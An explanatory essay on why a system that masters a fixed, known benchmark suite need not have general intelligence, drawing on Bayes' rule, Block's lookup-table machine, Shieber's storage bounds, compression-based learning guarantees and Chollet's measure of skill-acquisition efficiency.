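# Why mastering a fixed benchmark suite need not indicate general intelligence

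## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a task or set of test items, with a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. A fixed suite is a collection of benchmarks whose tasks developers know before anyone tests their systems. A system has mastered the suite when it meets a stated standard, usually that of skilled humans, on every benchmark in it. Some researchers take mastery of a broad enough suite as a sign of general intelligence. Critics answer that developers can engineer or train a system for any list of tasks they know, so mastery need not show anything about the system's ability on other tasks. Defenders reply that a long and varied list makes such preparation infeasible, and that a system that masters one is probably general.

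Benchmarks began as a way of avoiding talk of general intelligence. AI researchers in the 1960s promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that the US defence research agency DARPA, which had funded much of this work, later had to find out whether any of it was making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA settled on the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work on a narrow problem with public training data and are scored on data they have not seen. Grand claims returned with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and researchers now base those claims on benchmark scores. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026)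 argues that general intelligence has already arrived.

### Benchmarks, suites and scores

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, contains this item: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The system has to say who "they" refers to, which here is the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the answer to the demonstrators but leaves the grammar the same. The designers hoped that only a system with some common sense about councils and protests could get both versions right.

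A benchmark consists of many such items plus an answer key and a rule for turning answers into a number. For a model f and n items, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error as

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item (here, the sentence), yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from it. For the Winograd items ℓ is simply 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the error is the share of items the model gets wrong, and the familiar accuracy score is one minus that. Pure guessing between two candidates earns about 50%.

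A suite combines several benchmarks. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of language tasks, are the standard examples, and their creators present them as a framework for research towards general-purpose language understanding. Suites often report a single average score, but a high average is a weaker standard than mastery, because a system can average 90% and still fail one benchmark completely. That failure may matter a lot. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories, and likens its condition to amnesia.

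### Breadth and transfer

Writers use "general intelligence" in two senses and often slide between them. Breadth is the range of different tasks a system can already do. Transfer is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. (The mention of developers follows Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, who separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills.)

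Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by breadth. They list ten domains, from general knowledge to mental speed, weight each at 10%, and count a score of 100% as AGI. One sample item is to find the net force (zero) on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 m/s. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose scale appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), likewise grade generality by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered, up to "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks".

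The wiki of LessWrong, an online community concerned with AI risk, instead defines *general intelligence* by transfer across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. On this view, an AGI could learn a great variety of domains, including ones it "had no inkling of when it was switched on". The entry gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, as a counterexample because it plans over legal Go moves and cannot learn anything else.

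Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find the same split in published definitions, some of which concern AI that can do tasks out of the box and others AI that can learn to do them. They also deny that humans are general in any meaningful way, because people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution made important. One can accept much of this and still use the word "general", because skills transfer to new tasks in varying degrees. From here on, "general intelligence" means competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not prepared for, but not necessarily every conceivable task.

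The dispute is about whether a system's success on many tasks shows that it will succeed on tasks outside the suite. Hardly anyone doubts that a system with honest scores on fifty tasks can do those fifty. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a Sesame Street book in which Grover tours a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, sorted by room. He reaches a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that any benchmark, whatever its size, is likewise a closed and finite sample.

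Even researchers who define general intelligence by breadth do not fully trust a fixed list of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues include learning among their ten domains, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having solved the underlying task. They also tell evaluators to rephrase the questions or use similar ones, in case a developer has trained on the originals.

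### The argument

The critics' case has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers know the tasks in a fixed suite before anyone tests their systems on it.
2. For each task they know, developers can prepare a system to do well on it.
3. Preparation for one task need not help with any other.
4. Therefore a system can master the suite and still fail at tasks off the list, and mastery does not establish general intelligence.

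Premise 1 is true by the definition of a fixed suite. Keeping the test items secret weakens it only a little. Competitors under the Common Task Framework never saw the data used to score them, but they knew exactly what kind of problem it would contain.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where the word "can" leaves open how much time and money the preparation would take. Suppose a good team needs a year to prepare a system for one hard task. It doesn't follow that anyone can prepare a single system for a thousand such tasks, within one budget, before the suite goes out of date. Defenders of broad suites can use this objection to grant that every benchmark is beatable on its own and still deny that anyone could beat them all by preparing for them one at a time.

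Premise 3 is only a "need not" claim. Preparation sometimes does help elsewhere, and training one model on law, arithmetic and translation may also improve it at many other tasks. The critics' argument requires only that the gains can be confined to the tasks the model was prepared for. In programming, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) treats this as an empirical question, with a suite built to check whether skill at one kind of coding task carries over to others. It warns that academic groups, who often cannot afford to run many benchmarks, may mistake gains within one benchmark for a general improvement.

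There are three main ways to prepare a system to score high without generality, and the councilmen sentence can illustrate each. A model can repeat a memorised answer because its training data contained the sentence and its solution. A programmer can build a specialist by hand, studying such sentences and writing rules for resolving their pronouns, and the resulting program can do nothing else. Developers can also aim training at the test, producing thousands of similar sentences and adjusting the model on them until its score goes up. Each is a shortcut, meaning a way to score well on a test without the general ability its designers wanted to detect.

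### Three strengths of the conclusion

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument, and they often answer one as though it were another.

The most modest version of the claim is that mastering a benchmark does not logically entail generality. Roitblat (2025) makes this point most clearly in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. A general system would pass a test, but so could a system whose method works only on that test, so inferring generality from a pass commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. He suggests that a model might succeed on the Winograd items without common sense, because "feared" tends to occur near "councilmen" in ordinary text and "advocated" near "demonstrators".

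This is correct, but no finite set of observations entails a general claim. Passing a driving test, for example, doesn't entail that the new driver will cope with snow. Roitblat goes further, claiming that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring that general intelligence caused the right answers. That does not follow from the fallacy, because evidence can make a cause more likely without proving it, just as the missing cookies raise the odds that the culprit is someone who was in the kitchen.

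A stronger conclusion is that mastery is weak evidence of generality. Whether a score supports an inference depends on what else one assumes. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, yields the inference I. If I is only that the model will do equally well on new items of the same sort, it is enough to assume that the model is independent of the test data, that the items are independent draws from one source, and that there are enough of them. An inference to other benchmarks also assumes that performance holds up when the problem and the data change. An inference to a broad capacity needs all of these assumptions plus a theory of what the capacity is and how it affects test performance, and it can fail if any of them is wrong.

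With people, we can make many of these assumptions without testing them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the point with IQ tests. The puzzle-solving skill that the tests measure may correlate with a wider set of capacities in humans, but nothing guarantees the same correlation in a machine that acquired the skill in another way. They conclude that excellent performance on one type of task cannot justify assumptions about broader capacities. But a benchmark suite can cover many more types of task than the verbal and visual puzzles they have in mind, and the more it covers, the less their conclusion applies to it.

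The boldest conclusion is that developers will in practice take the shortcut. This is a prediction about money, effort and incentives, so logic cannot settle it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting it, which is that a benchmark makes performance an explicit target, and people can exploit a measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data very similar or identical to the tests. But developers have a reason to take the shortcut only if it requires less money or effort than the honest route, and defenders deny that it does for a very broad suite.

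### What mastery is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the two sides part. Let G stand for "the system is generally intelligent" and M for "the system masters the suite". Then

P(G | M) = P(M | G) × P(G) / [P(M | G) × P(G) + P(M | not G) × P(not G)]

The left side is the probability that a system is general given that it has mastered the suite. P(G) is the prior, the probability one gave to generality before seeing any scores. P(M | G) is the probability that a general system would master the suite, and P(M | not G) is the probability that a non-general system would.

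Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 systems are general, a prior of 20%, and that a general system has a 90% chance of mastering the suite. (The chance is below 100% because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks.) Then 18 of the general systems succeed. If a non-general system has a 60% chance of mastering the suite, 48 of the other 80 succeed too, so 18 of the 66 successful systems are general, and mastery raises the probability that a system is general only from 20% to 27%. If a non-general system has a 5% chance, 4 of the 80 succeed, so 18 of the 22 successful systems are general, and mastery raises the probability to 82%.

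| Chance that a non-general system masters the suite | Probability that a system which masters it is general |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 22.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 1% | 96% |

In the top row, mastery is no evidence of generality, because general and non-general systems succeed equally often. The prior also matters. If non-general systems have a 5% chance of mastery, a prior of 20% rises to about 82%, but a prior of 5% rises only to about 49%. Two people with different priors can still agree on how strong the evidence is, which depends on the ratio of P(M | G) to P(M | not G). Since both sides expect a general system to do well, they mostly disagree about P(M | not G).

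All three conclusions concern P(M | not G), the probability that a non-general system masters the suite. The claim that mastery does not entail generality means that this probability is above zero. The claim that mastery is weak evidence of generality means that it is not far below P(M | G). The prediction that developers will take shortcuts is a reason to think it is high, because the non-general systems in question are the ones people build and enter for the test, not programs picked at random, which would have no chance.

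Those who treat mastery of a suite as evidence of general intelligence think that the broader the suite, the less likely a non-general system is to master it. Suppose a suite has fifty benchmarks and a non-general system has a 95% chance of mastering each. If these chances are independent, its chance of mastering all fifty is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8%. But they are unlikely to be independent. If one team prepares for all fifty with the same method and budget, success on one benchmark will tend to go with success on the others, and the true figure could be anywhere between 8% and 95%. Bayes' rule does not supply this figure. Estimating it requires evidence about how hard it is to prepare for many known tasks at once, what developers have done when they faced such suites, and whether scores stay high when the questions change.

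## Theory: passing a test by memorised answers

The crudest way to prepare a system for a known test is to store the right answers for it to look up. Hardly anyone would call such a system intelligent, so it is a useful extreme case. If a lookup table, which pairs each possible input with a stored answer, could pass every test of behaviour, then no score could establish intelligence on its own. Philosophers have argued about such a table for decades, and much of the argument is about how big it would have to be.

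### Block's machine

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) sets out to refute the view that a capacity for the right behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. He gives his opponents a demanding version of that view, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must be able to handle everything the judge might have typed as well as what the judge did type, which is more than any benchmark requires.

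He then describes a machine that meets the definition.

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has finitely many words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
2. Keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A very large team of programmers makes these judgments. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer.
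3. Record the surviving strings on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

A tidier version stores the conversations as a tree, with a branch for each message the judge could type and one reply on each branch.

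In Block's view the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He thinks the machine would be unintelligent even if the tape had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing would still be too simple to count as thought. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it. Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could still be intelligent, as long as they didn't just retrieve stored responses.

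The idea predates Block's paper. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who noted in 1956 that a machine with a big enough "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching the ordinary concept of it.

### How large the table would be

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Descartes made a similar objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument", whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and in practice no machine could have enough of these arrangements for all the situations of life.

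The difficulty is that the table grows exponentially with the number of turns. If the judge had only ten sentences to choose from at each turn, the table would need 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second (one for each pair of sentences), 1,000 for the third and 10⁵⁰ for the fiftieth.

Real judges have far more than ten sentences to choose from. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, because only the judge's fifty sentences multiply, but on the same assumptions it still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That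 A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, made mostly from 10,000 common words, and still counts over 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. Fifty exchanges then give more than 10¹⁸³⁰⁰ positions. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which looks like a slip, but at this size it makes no difference.)

Shieber asked how long a conversation has to be before no table that fits in the universe could cover it. If conversations carry n bits, there are about 2ⁿ of them to store, so a store of S bits runs out when n reaches log₂ S. His assumptions about S strongly favour the table. He lets every cube one Planck length across (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) hold one bit, because storing information more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He uses the time since the big bang to calculate that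 the part of the universe that could affect the machine has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The product is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰, and log₂ of that is roughly 670. English carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so the table can't cover conversations longer than about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

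Because the limit depends on the logarithm of S, large errors in S hardly change it. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, still less than five minutes of talk. Physicists' better estimates are lower, at about 10¹²⁰ bits, because the holographic principle says that the surface area of a region limits the information inside it.

A table that covers only some conversations might also pass by luck. Shieber addresses this by treating the judge's questions as random samples from all possible ones. Suppose a system counts as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The probability that a system without the capacity would reply sensibly to at least three quarters of k random sequences is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000. A table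 that covered even half of the possible conversations would still be exponentially large. The calculation assumes that the judge draws the questions uniformly and independently, which real judges don't do, though Shieber points out that a judge who follows up on suspicious answers may catch an impostor sooner.

A store the size of the universe would be useless because a question would take billions of years to reach the far side. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay. A larger store holds more conversations but takes longer to answer, because signals cannot travel faster than light. With updated figures and no allowance for travel time, a store the size of the universe could cover at most 36.6 seconds of speech. If a signal has to reach the edge of the store and return before the test ends, the largest usable store has a radius of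 about 13 light-seconds, and the limit falls to about 27 seconds, or 90 words. This limit does not depend on the size or age of the universe. A store one mile in radius that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover only 5.6 seconds of speech.

All of this applies to pure tables, which keep a separate entry for every conversation. Block suggests several ways to shrink his machine. The judge could stick to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine could imitate a bored or rambling person, or combine a few trees with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. McDermott objects that the effective tricks are no longer lookup. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate copy of the whole later conversation for every possible name, while a program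 with one labelled storage slot needs a single copy. But a program that uses many such devices and keeps track of topics and grammar is an ordinary piece of AI research, and nobody can assume that it lacks intelligence.

### What the machine proves

Block replies that the size of the table doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what the concept of intelligence amounts to, and one logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible. A comment posted online under the name NedBlock (2010) reads: "Of course the machine is impossible but that is OK". In the original paper, Block was less willing to concede that the machine was physically impossible, and speculated that infinitely divisible matter might let the tapes fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that the holographic limit holds however finely matter divides.

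Someone who wants to keep a behavioural definition of intelligence could require the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search or store. Block says this concedes his point, because the definition now refers to what happens inside the machine. Shieber agrees about the logic but thinks that a long enough open conversation can show from the outside, with a tiny chance of error, that the machine meets the requirement. The two positions are compatible. Block's argument shows that P(M | not G), the probability that a system without general intelligence passes, is not zero as a matter of logic. Shieber's shows that, for open conversation, pure memorisation adds practically nothing to that probability. Other kinds of unintelligent program might still add a good deal, and Shieber says he has answered only one argument against the Turing Test.

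Two critics dispute even the logic of Block's argument. McDermott doubts that the table is obviously unintelligent. He imagines that cognitive science produces a computer model of Aunt Bertha, which is intelligent if any program is. Because the test lasts an hour, the model can receive only finitely many inputs. A compiler (a program that rewrites other programs, often to make them faster) could therefore replace the instruction "read the message and react" with a separate branch for each possible message, and work out each reaction in advance. It could then do the same for every later message until the hour is used up, producing a gigantic list of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. None of these steps changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which its intelligence could have disappeared.

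One of McDermott's own premises seems to count against this ingenious argument. He rules out a table made by actors who improvise every possible reply in advance, because a judge who used it would be talking to the actors after a delay. The compiler similarly works out the model's reactions beforehand, so a judge who used its table would seem to be talking to the model after a delay. McDermott would probably reply that the compiler's operations are mindless, unlike the actors' improvisation. But the compiler works out the reactions of the model, which he assumes has a mind.

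Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this. On his account, the example even supports a form of behaviourism. Block had already discussed behaviour that might reveal a table, such as ignorance of recent news or silence once the recorded hour is over. He replied that a castaway can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that people can't talk forever either. These replies are fair if the question is whether something thinks, but less convincing if general intelligence includes success on unprepared tasks. A table can't produce anything beyond its last entry, whereas a person who dies after ninety years of conversation could have answered another question the day before.

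### Why size does not protect a published list

The size argument depends on the judge being free to ask anything. Shieber notes that if the judge asks only questions the machine's programmers have prepared for, the transcript will look like a pass but will not be evidence of general ability. Researchers call this a cooked demo. Every developer is in the same position as those programmers when a benchmark's items are published, even if nobody intends to cheat.

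The answer key to a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,000 questions and four options each fits in 3.5 kilobytes, about as much as a page or two of plain text. Recording which of four options is right takes two bits, so the whole key takes 28,000 bits. A program that stores the key and outputs the answers in order scores 100%.

Shuffling the questions only makes the program slightly larger. It could store a 64-bit fingerprint of each question, a number computed from the text, next to the two-bit answer, and the table would grow to about 116 kilobytes. Requiring longer answers doesn't make memorisation much harder. Solutions of 2,000 characters each to 1,000 programming problems take up about two megabytes.

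Combining many benchmarks in a suite doesn't change this. Each extra question adds two bits to the key, whereas each extra turn of an open conversation multiplies the size of Block's table by the number of things the judge could say. The key for fifty benchmarks of 14,000 questions each would take up 175 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The defenders' claim that breadth makes preparation infeasible is therefore false for plain memorisation of any suite whose items and answers are public. A language model can even acquire part of the key by accident, through contamination (test items in its training data).

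Whether memorised answers can pass an interactive test depends more on the number of possible exchanges than on the format. If the tester always sends the same messages in the same order, a short list of replies is enough, however conversational the transcript looks. But if a multiple-choice test draws fresh questions from a very large pool each time, a table of answers has to cover the whole pool.

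### When a short program is evidence

The answer key is short compared with Block's table but long compared with the questions it answers, at two bits for each. A program much shorter than the key cannot simply contain it, so it must exploit some pattern in the questions. According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that a Turing Test candidate should also have to be of reasonable size, so that passing would show it had compressed information about the world.

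Blumer and colleagues (1987) made part of this idea precise in *Occam's Razor*. They proved that an efficient method that always finds a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations also learns, meaning that its rule will probably be close to right on new observations. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, discusses a partial converse from 1990. It showed that if a family of rules allows lists of exceptions and an algorithm can learn it in this sense, then an algorithm can also learn it by compression.

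A simple version of the guarantee runs as follows. Suppose a program that someone can write in k bits answers n test items correctly, and that the items are independent draws from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further items from that source is at most

ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For this proof, a program is bad if it would get more than a share ε of the source's items wrong. The chance that a given bad program gets n random items right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are 2ᵏ programs of k bits, so the chance that at least one bad program gets all n right is at most 2ᵏ × e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The formula holds even if the developers looked at all n items and searched every k-bit program for one that fits.

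For example, suppose the source produces pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and a program of 1,000 bits adds 100,000 random pairs correctly. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives (693.1 + 4.6) / 100,000, or about 0.7%. So one can be 99% confident that the program gets at least 99.3% of such sums right, including sums that nobody has tried. If the program had made some mistakes on the test, a similar formula would give a weaker guarantee. With the same k, n and δ, the error rate on new items could be up to about six percentage points above the observed one.

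The guarantee disappears when k is much larger than n. For the 28,000-bit answer key and its 14,000 questions, the formula gives an error rate of at most 139%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a language model with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the bound on the same test is nearly 80 million percent. A program can still be accurate without a guarantee. A table of all one million sums of numbers from 0 to 999 takes about 11 million bits, so the formula gives it no guarantee after 100,000 items, even though every answer in it is correct. Large models may also generalise well, but the theorem cannot establish this from their scores on a test their developers could have trained them on.

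A held-out test avoids this problem. If the developers finish the program before anyone draws the questions, the bound has to cover only one program instead of 2ᵏ, so the k ln 2 term drops out. A perfect score on 14,000 fresh questions then bounds the error rate at about 0.03% with 99% confidence, regardless of the program's length.

There is some disagreement about why short programs earn the guarantee. The proof uses only the number of candidates, so it would work equally well for any 2ᵏ programs listed beforehand, however long or inelegant. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to the common claim that such results explain or prove Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. Others give compression more significance. Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) treats understanding as the possession of a compact program that exploits the structure of the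 world. Scott Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* takes seriously the idea that the difference between an exponentially large table and a compact program matters to whether a machine thinks.

Even for a very short program, the theorem's guarantee covers only new items from the same source. If the addition program kept only the last four digits of each result, it would be right on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 but wrong on 6,000 + 7,000, and further test items from the original source would never reveal the fault. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that the program can multiply.

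The bound is uninformative when the items are whole tasks and a suite of fifty benchmarks is treated as a sample of n = 50 from some population of tasks. With k = 1,000, the formula gives a maximum error rate of about 1,400%, and the bound falls below 100% only for programs shorter than about 65 bits, or eight characters of text. The formula also requires tasks drawn at random, but developers usually choose tasks that are interesting and easy to score. If someone drew fifty tasks at random after the system was finished, success on all of them would show with 99% confidence that it fails on at most about 9% of the tasks in that population. A fixed suite cannot supply this evidence because developers know its tasks in advance.

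## Theory: building or training a system for known tasks

Keeping test items secret prevents a system from passing with stored answers, but developers can still prepare it for a known task. A chess engine can play positions it has never seen, and a translation program can translate new sentences, but each handles only its own task. A collection of such specialists could therefore pass held-out tests on every benchmark in a suite without any general ability.

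### A dispatcher and its specialists

Developers could build such a system by writing or training one specialist for each benchmark, then adding a dispatcher, a program that recognises which benchmark an item comes from and passes it to the right specialist. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, discusses this technique under the name "big switch". One of his examples is a robot that detects whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the appropriate program.

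The dispatcher is usually easy to build, because a chess position, a photograph and a request for computer code look nothing alike, and choosing among fifty benchmarks takes less than six bits of information. The system is about as large as its specialists combined, so it grows in proportion to the length of the suite, as the answer key did. Given an item from a fifty-first task, the dispatcher will find no match or pick the wrong specialist.

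This system cannot master the suite if it includes even one task for which nobody can build a specialist. A specialist can handle at least one well-known type of intelligence-test item, even though psychologists design such items to measure general ability. In the 1960s, Evans's *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric Analogy Problems* described a program called ANALOGY for items that show figures A, B and C and ask which of several other figures is to C as B is to A. Suppose A is a triangle inside a square, B is the square alone, and C is a dot inside a circle. ANALOGY works roughly as follows.

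1. It describes each figure as a list of objects and relations, such as "triangle inside square". To check whether one shape is inside another, it draws a line outwards from the first and counts how often the line crosses the outline of the second. An odd number means "inside".
2. It matches the objects in A with those in B and notes what has appeared, disappeared or changed. Here the square has a match and the triangle has gone, so the rule is to remove the inner object.
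3. It applies the rule to C, which leaves the circle alone, and adjusts the rule if necessary.
4. It picks the candidate answer that fits best.

*Evan's Geometric Analogy Program* (Bundy, 1979) reconstructs the method in a few pages of code. The top level of the code finds a rule, applies it and selects an answer.

ANALOGY can solve items that Evans never drew, so it is more than a lookup table. But it was Evans who noticed that these items come down to objects, relations and a short list of changes. Chollet concludes that in cases like this the developers are solving the test, not the AI. Hernández-Orallo likewise thinks that such benchmarks evaluate the researchers more than their systems. These judgments slightly understate ANALOGY's role, since it found the rule for each new item, but it did so using a method that Evans supplied and that works only on figures of this kind.

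### Skill that developers can buy

ANALOGY got its skill from knowledge that its programmer built in. Chollet calls such knowledge "priors" and argues that developers can reach any level of skill they like by adding either priors or training data. Few people would dispute the claim about priors, since nobody expects a chatbot made of hand-written if-statements to handle anything its author did not plan for. Chollet compares a program that encodes an engineer's solution to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. The claim about training data is less obvious, because a system that learns from data seems to acquire the skill itself.

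His example is a table that stores game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. This counts as learning, since the table improves with every entry, and the program can handle new situations that resemble stored ones. But how far it can generalize from its examples depends only on the fixed rule for measuring similarity, so more data never makes it better at handling situations unlike any it has stored.

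Pole balancing is a simple game in which this can work well. The player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the angle is changing. If we divide the range of each number into ten parts, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. A computer could try actions for each combination in a simulator and store the best one.

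Chollet says such a table could solve any task with unlimited training data, "such as any video game". In practice this depends on how many situations the game contains. With twenty numbers describing each situation instead of four, the table would need 10²⁰ entries. The player may never meet most of those situations, and a good similarity rule can ignore details that don't matter, but this is the same problem that made Block's conversation table impossible to build. So the example proves that high skill does not entail generality, but not that real systems get their skill this way. In 2019 Chollet thought they more or less did. He regarded the deep learning models of the time, including OpenAI Five, which had beaten top players at Dota 2, as similar to nearest-match tables. He allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly, but said high scores earned with unlimited practice could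 not show that they did.

The same reasoning applies to suites. Chollet discusses several, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, and objects that developers know all the tasks in advance and can build in knowledge or train for each one. Adding more such tasks, he argues, does not produce "a qualitatively different kind of evaluation". Human intelligence tests also use many tasks, but their designers assume that test-takers have not practised. He is right that a longer list of known tasks is still a test of known tasks, but this doesn't settle how hard the longer list is to prepare for, which is what defenders of broad suites care about.

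### New to the system or new to its developers

Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and writes rules that tell cats from dogs. The finished program has never processed a photograph, so in one sense all 1,000 are new to it, and a perfect score on them would look like impressive generalisation. Chollet would count only what he calls developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This in effect treats the developers as part of the system. In the example, only photographs the engineer had not seen would count.

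Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization by how far a system can go beyond what it and its developers have encountered. Local generalization means handling new examples of the same task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalization means handling a whole field of related activities, including situations nobody planned for. An example is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Held-out items in a fixed suite test local generalization and give at most weak evidence of the other two.

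However, the difference between a new item and a new task is a matter of degree. Some video-game benchmarks use a program to generate new levels for each test. Chollet treats these as new items of an old task, and points out that developers who have the generator can practise on as many levels as they like. The General Game Playing competition goes further, because the competing programs receive the rules of a game only when it starts, although developers already know the language that describes the rules. Hernández-Orallo agrees that this makes it difficult to specialise in particular games, but adds that many of the good programs in the competition would be helpless at Atari video games, and vice versa.

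Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has a milder version of this difficulty. He kept 200 of its tasks private, and each has its own rule, which the test-taker has to infer from about three examples. But all the tasks are puzzles on coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, and he published 800 others. A developer who can't prepare for a particular private task can still prepare for grid puzzles in general.

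### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified symbols, his measure is

I = average over tasks of [w × D / (P + E)]

where w is the value of doing the task well, D is the task's generalization difficulty, P stands for priors and E for experience. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through.) A system scores high if it becomes good at tasks that demand a lot of adaptation after starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant training.

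Chollet defines D, P and E using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The "solution" to a task here means the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- P is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E adds up the useful information that training offers at each step and the system has not yet absorbed, again as a share of the solution. A slow learner needs the same information several times, so E can exceed 1.
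- D is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had the untrained system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Chollet is interested in cases where the test differs from the training. His definition of D can therefore seem odd beside the theorems about short programs, which treat a short fit to the data as a good sign but cover only new items from the same source. In his example, a system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". The shortest rule may be "true if above zero", but it fails if the next case is −0.1 with the label "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds.

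An example with invented numbers shows how the measure treats skill that was built in or trained. Three systems reach the same high skill at one task. The example omits w, which is the same for all three.

| System | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty D | D / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Specialist | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

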